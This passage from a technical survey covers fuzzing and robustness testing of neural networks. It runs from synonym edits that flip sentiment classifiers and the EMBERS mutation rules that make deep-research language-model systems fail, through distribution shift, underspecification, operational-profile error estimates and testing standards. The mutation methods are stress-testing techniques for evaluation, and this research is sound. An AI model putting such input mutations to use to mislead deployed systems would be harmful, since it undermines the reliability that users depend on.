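The argument about pixel noise doesn't apply directly to language models, because text is discrete. Even the smallest edit replaces one symbol with another, which can be a large change in the network's input. Changing "1984" to "1985" alters one character but may change the correct answer.

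Chen and colleagues tested a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative by replacing words with synonyms or adding synonyms beside them. After 100 such edits, the prediction had changed for 32% of the reviews when the words were chosen at random and for 76% when an explanation guided the choice. A language model classified at least 75% of the altered reviews as keeping their original sentiment. Ordinary-looking edits can therefore change many predictions, but some of these changes may be justified because the edits also changed the review's sentiment.

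In larger systems, researchers can base mutations on faults they have already seen. In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested "deep research" systems, in which a language model splits a question into smaller ones, searches the web, and combines what it finds. They examined 384 incorrect runs and traced each to its earliest uncorrected error. In 65.6% of the runs, the system made that error while forming its smaller questions, for example by dropping a necessary detail.

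They turned these defects into nine mutation rules. One replaces a name with an indirect description, another adds true but irrelevant background, and a third rewrites a search query in colloquial language. A language model makes each change and searches the web to check that the facts still hold. The seeds are questions that the system answered correctly in three separate runs, and a wrong answer to the altered question counts as a failure.

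Li and colleagues compared EMBERS with RobustAlpacaEval, which paraphrases questions, and DR-Arena, which builds new research tasks from live web pages. Each method had 24 hours in each of 16 settings. EMBERS recorded 8,340 failures in total. Two people then judged samples of 384 inputs per method:

| Method | Failures relative to paraphrasing | Still asks for the same thing | Keeps the information needed to answer |
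|---|---|---|---|
| RobustAlpacaEval | 1.0 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| DR-Arena | 2.5 | 28.1% | 65.9% |
| EMBERS | 7.9 | 93.5% | 88.8% |

Paraphrasing was the safest method and found the fewest failures. EMBERS found many more while keeping most questions intact, so past defects seem to be a useful guide. Part of its advantage came from speed, because it ran 4.45 times as many tests as paraphrasing. Its failure rate per test was about 1.8 times that of paraphrasing and only about 3% higher than DR-Arena's, although many of DR-Arena's failures came from questions whose meaning had changed.

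The two rules with the highest failure rates may also have damaged the most questions. The rule that makes context less explicit had a failure rate of 66%, and the rule that replaces names with obscure descriptions had a rate of 55%. Li and colleagues examined the faulty inputs in a sample and found that 63% had lost a detail needed to identify the answer. In one, the mutation replaced the year and score in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague descriptions that no longer identified the countries, so a wrong answer to it is not evidence of a defect.

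Chance also produces apparent failures, because these systems can answer the same question differently each time. A system that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three initial runs, and would then fail one in five later runs even if the question stayed the same. EMBERS ran each altered question only once. Rerunning the original questions as often as the altered ones would show how many of the failures the mutations caused.

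## Evidence from changed data and deployed systems: what a fuzzing result can show

All of these tests start from inputs that the tester already has. A network in use receives inputs from other cameras, places and people, and a good fuzzing result is evidence of reliability only if it also holds for those inputs. A direct test would be to fuzz many networks, deploy them all, and check whether those that did well in fuzzing made fewer errors in use. A close substitute is to compare how networks perform on artificially corrupted images with how they perform on new photographs.

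### From synthetic corruptions to new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions altered existing images and included adversarial perturbations and 38 corruptions, among them the noise, blur and fog that fuzzers also use. The natural conditions used unmodified images from other sources, including ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original. People label the two sets about equally well, but all 78 ordinarily trained networks were less accurate on ImageNetV2.

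Networks that do better on the original test set also tend to do better on new images, so a raw score on new images mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to the ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the original ones. A network's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

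Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new images. If networks with 80% accuracy on the original set typically score 69% on the new images, one that scores 71% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Several networks were unusually robust to corruptions but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2. A tester therefore can't use an average corruption score to tell which networks will do better on new photographs than their ordinary accuracy predicts.

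Some kinds of robustness did carry over. Adversarially trained networks gave more consistent predictions across neighbouring video frames, scoring an average of 6.7 points above the curve on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. However, this training also lowers ordinary accuracy. On the frames where each network did worst, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the two datasets than a ResNet-50 without it. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which did well on corrupted images, also scored 11.2 points above the curve on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

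Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped most consistently, but the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Real changes of setting can cost far more accuracy than that. The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) contains ten datasets in which the data come from different places, times or groups of people. The table gives the results for three of its image-classification tasks:

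| Task | What changes | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | The camera traps | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumours in lymph-node tissue | The hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify land use in satellite images | The years, with results for the worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that gives rare species the same weight as common ones. On the tissue images, the error rate rose from 6.8% to 29.7%.

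The two error rates come from different images, so some of that rise could be because the new hospital's images are harder. Results on these images also varied by several points between training runs. The satellite comparison avoids the first problem because the researchers kept the test images the same and trained a second network on a mixture that included images from the later years. That network reached 48.6%, so the images were not too hard to learn.

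The benchmark shows how large such losses can be but not how common they are, because its creators selected datasets with large losses. They left out a driving dataset on which object recognition was not appreciably worse in new locations.

Earlier research suggests that staining differences are the main source of variation between hospitals in datasets like this one. A different stain shifts the colour of many pixels in the same direction, so a fuzzer that only adds independent noise is badly suited to finding sensitivity to stain. A fuzzer that changes colours could find it if the tester knew roughly how the colours might differ.

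Newer pathology models have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested ten large networks pretrained on tissue images. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and classifiers could identify the centre more accurately than the type of cancer. Errors in cancer type came from similarities with images of other classes from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 such models and found none fully robust. Correcting for differences in both staining and the networks' internal features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

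### Networks with equal test scores

Two networks can have the same accuracy on a test set but behave differently on other data, even if they were trained in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on i.i.d. test data. The developer can't tell from that score which of them will do well under other conditions.

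They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same procedure, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training, not a fuzzer's seed image). They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They then tested all of them on corrupted images at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in points:

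| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied about 20 times as much. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on corrupted ones. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied much less, although the networks often made different errors on it. On average, two ResNet-50s disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

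D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten versions from different random starting weights and tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Their accuracy varied more on these images than on the standard test set. The predicted probabilities of two versions were almost equally accurate on the four familiar camera types, but differed markedly in accuracy on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

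A fuzzing result therefore applies to one trained network, not to the training procedure. If the developer retrains the network with a different random seed, its failures may change even if its test accuracy doesn't. Training on data from several sources may reduce this problem. In most of the *WILDS* datasets, which include several hospitals, cameras or other sources in training, results varied between runs about as much under new conditions as under familiar ones.

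### Recent results on current models

Making a model robust to small artificial changes doesn't guarantee better results on difficult natural images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models that process images and text, robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary version in most cases across classification, marking out objects, and answering questions about images. Larger models aren't necessarily more robust either, according to *VLM-RobustBench* (2026).

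Accuracy can also hide changes in a model's behaviour. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 19 types of corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because it changed unstable wrong answers into right ones. Suppose it changes 4% of a model's answers from right to wrong, 5% from wrong to right, and 3% from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, although 12% of the answers have changed. A fuzzer that starts only from correctly classified images would detect only the changes from right to wrong.

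Synthetic corruptions can nevertheless help a tester predict which images will fail after a real physical change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, studied 44 classifiers and photographs of ImageNet images that had been shown on a screen or printed on paper. For each original image that a classifier labelled correctly, they calculated the average probability that it gave the right class under 18 synthetic corruptions. They ranked the images by this average, lowest first, and checked how many of the real failures came from the first 20%:

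| Ranking method | Failures found, mild screen conditions | Failures found, mild print conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Average probability under geometric and brightness-curve changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the original image | 58% | 36% |

Choosing images at random would find about 20%. When Wei and colleagues swapped corruption scores between images in the same class, the ranking did only slightly better than chance, so the scores contain information about individual images. But under the harshest print conditions, even the original ranking was close to chance.

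Wei and colleagues compared images within each network, so their results are compatible with the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found when comparing networks with one another. An image close to a decision boundary may be sensitive to many kinds of change, so corruption tests can identify it as fragile without showing how often the network will fail in a new setting. A tester could use the scores from these tests to decide which images to photograph again under real conditions.

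### A screening system in use

Taori and colleagues cite the deployment of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease as a warning about laboratory accuracy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), by Beede and colleagues, describes how Google's system worked in clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too low in quality to grade, partly because of poor lighting in the clinics. Slow internet connections delayed results.

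Noise fuzzing with the usual oracle would probably have missed the problem with image quality, because that oracle counts only a changed diagnosis as a failure, not a refusal to give one. If the tester had counted refusals too, darkening the images might well have produced many, and strong noise might have as well. Neither test could have predicted the 21% figure, which depends on how often the clinics produce poor images. A trial with 300 photographs from the clinics would have estimated it to within about five percentage points.

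### What zero flips in 10,000 trials shows

A noise test does give a precise result if its trials are independent. Suppose that each noisy copy flips the prediction with probability p. The chance of seeing no flips in n copies is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 copies, the bound is 0.03%. It applies only to the kind and strength of noise in the test.

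The bound also depends on where the seeds came from. If the tester draws 10,000 test images at random and makes one noisy copy of each, the bound applies to new images from the same source. If the tester instead makes 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images, the 0.03% bound applies only to the average flip rate of those 100 images. Even if 3% of all images were so fragile that they nearly always flipped, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. For new images, the 10,000 trials therefore let the tester rule out only a fragile share larger than about 3%.

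Noise trials don't cover kinds of images that are missing from the seeds, however many trials are run. Suppose that 1% of the inputs in use are low-light images, that the test set has none, and that the network misclassifies 20% of them. These errors add 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2 percentage points, to the overall error rate, which is 2,000 errors per million inputs. The tester still finds no flips in 10,000 trials, and the bound is still 0.03%. A million trials without a flip would lower the bound to 0.0003% but would not reveal any of the 2,000 errors. A random sample of 1,500 labelled inputs from actual use would have a 95% chance of containing at least one misclassified low-light image.

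### Why a fuzzer's trials are not independent

The bound does not apply to a coverage-guided campaign, because the fuzzer uses the result of each trial to choose later ones. For example, the fuzzer in the machine-learning framework MindSpore uses a mutated image as a new seed only if the network classifies the image correctly and the image raises coverage, according to MindSpore's *AI Model Security Testing Design*.

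Images that descend from the same seed share much of their noise. Suppose a fuzzer adds 25 rounds of noise to a seed, makes two copies of the result, and adds a different 26th round to each. If all rounds are equally strong and clipping has no effect, the copies share 25 of their 26 rounds, or 96% of the noise variance. If one copy keeps its label, the other probably will too, so ten thousand such copies may provide little more information than a handful of independent ones.

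The fuzzer also uses some seeds far more than others, builds up noise over several mutations, and favours images with unusual activations. Dividing failures by trials therefore does not give the flip rate for any particular kind of noise. The result may be too high because the noise has accumulated, or too low because the fuzzer rarely used the most fragile seeds.

A tester can solve this by separating the search from the measurement. After the campaign, the tester draws new seeds at random, adds noise at a strength fixed in advance, and counts the flips. The seeds must be new if the developer has retrained the network on failures from the campaign, since the network may have learned to handle altered copies of the old ones.

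### Weighting errors by how the network is used

Even an accurate flip rate shows only whether predictions change, not whether they are right. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels every input "dog", which makes it perfectly robust but useless. A fuzzer that started from pictures of dogs would never find a failure in this classifier.

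Their method estimates the probability that the network will misclassify the next input it receives in use. It divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, it estimates the network's error rate, λᵢ, and the probability that an input in use falls in that cell, Opᵢ. These probabilities make up the operational profile. The overall error rate is the weighted sum

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

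A simplified example with three large groups in place of small cells shows how much the weights matter:

| Condition | Error rate | Share of inputs in summer | Added error | Share of inputs in winter | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.1% | 94% | 0.094% | 85% | 0.085% |
| Dusk | 1% | 5% | 0.050% | 5% | 0.050% |
| Low light | 20% | 1% | 0.200% | 10% | 2.000% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.34% | 100% | 2.1% |

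The network is the same in both seasons, but its overall error rate is about six times as high in winter.

Zhao and colleagues combine the uncertainties of both factors because both are estimates. If the standard errors are 4 points for the 20% error rate in low light and 0.2 points for the 1% share of inputs in low light, the added error of 0.20% has a standard error of about 0.06 points and a 95% upper bound of about 0.29%. In this example, uncertainty about how often the network will receive low-light inputs matters as much as uncertainty about its error rate on them.

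Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the full method on points in a unit square, so each input has only two coordinates. They measured the smallest distance between points with different labels and used it to choose cells small enough that all the points in a cell should share one correct label. This gave 62,500 cells (250 × 250). They estimated the operational profile by smoothing the density of the existing data, and each cell's error rate by testing random points inside it.

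The result depends on several assumptions:

- The existing data represent the inputs that the network will meet in use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples for every class, whatever their frequency in use.
- The estimates for different cells are independent, and so are the estimates of a cell's error rate and its probability.
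- The correct label stays the same throughout each cell. If a cell contains data with different labels, the method treats every input in it as an error, which is the cautious choice.
- In cells that contain no data, the network does better than random guessing. The method takes the network's most common prediction there as the correct label.

The last assumption is weakest where a tester most needs information. Suppose a cell represents a kind of fog missing from the data, and the network gives 80% of the cell's images the same wrong label. The method would accept that label as correct and report an error rate of 20% or less, when the true rate is at least 80%.

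The work required grows even faster than the number of pixels. Dividing the range of each pixel in a 28 by 28 image in half would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits. Any practical version has to use a sample of cells or a shorter description of the image, and so needs further assumptions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to make it more practical and tries it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It also explains how an engineer can work backwards from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle to a target error rate for the classifier.

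Dong and colleagues distinguish assessment testing, which estimates how reliable a system is, from debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible. Coverage-guided fuzzing is debug testing, and an operational profile can make it more useful by directing the search towards inputs that are common in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that testers who ignore the profile are likely to spend their budget on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use.

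### Where fuzzing is useful

The strongest practical argument for fuzzing is that other methods are often unavailable. Formal verification can prove that no perturbation within a given range changes a prediction, but it is hard to apply to large networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) presents testing as a complement that needs less computation and works on state-of-the-art networks. Testing does not provide such a proof, but it can find counterexamples or contribute evidence to an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

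A counterexample is useful even if nobody knows how often such failures occur. If slightly darkening a photograph makes a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the developer can examine the image, confirm the error and look for its cause. MindSpore's documentation recommends fuzzing for this kind of defect analysis and for improving the model afterwards. One confirmed failure is enough to disprove the claim that the network never fails under that change, which thousands of passing images could not prove.

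Fuzzing also suits regression testing, in which a developer repeats the same tests after every change to check that nothing has become worse. The developer can save the confirmed failures from one version, run them on the next, and add new mutations to find new failures. At the speed of Zhang and Sui's batched fuzzer on traffic signs, 10,000 images would take about 24 seconds. D'Amour and colleagues found that a retrained network can keep its test accuracy but behave differently under stress, which makes these checks more important.

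A noise test is most informative when noise is part of the requirement. *VLM-RobustBench* includes low-light sensor noise among the common defects of real images. Suppose a manufacturer requires a classifier to keep at least 99.9% of its predictions under a camera's measured noise. About 3,000 independent noisy images with no changed prediction are enough to show this with 95% confidence. If the test plan allows one changed prediction, it needs about 4,700 images. The test noise should match the camera's in strength and in pattern across pixels, and the tester should use random sampling for this measurement. Coverage guidance can then help in a separate search for failures.

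Labelling is often the most expensive part of testing. Guo and colleagues also describe using coverage to choose which images in a large unlabelled collection are most worth labelling. This may be more useful than making new images if the collection comes from actual use, because its images already contain changes in light, equipment and surroundings that the tester might not have thought of. However, the chosen images are not a random sample, so the network's error rate on them can't be taken as its error rate in use.

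### Testing standards and the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article does not mention fuzzing or coverage and sets no minimum flip rate or noise level. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Its cybersecurity provisions mention adversarial examples, but random noise is a poor way to find them.

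Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. A noise test with a fixed sample size and a maximum flip rate could meet part of this requirement for a camera with known noise. A count of failures from an adaptive fuzzer could not easily do so, and nor could neuron coverage, because neither estimates the probability of failure.

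ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage and several related measures, but it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on the robustness of neural networks, deals with formal methods, which aim to prove that a property holds over a whole range of inputs. A developer who cites high neuron coverage as evidence of robustness would therefore still have to show that high coverage predicts fewer errors for that network and its intended use.
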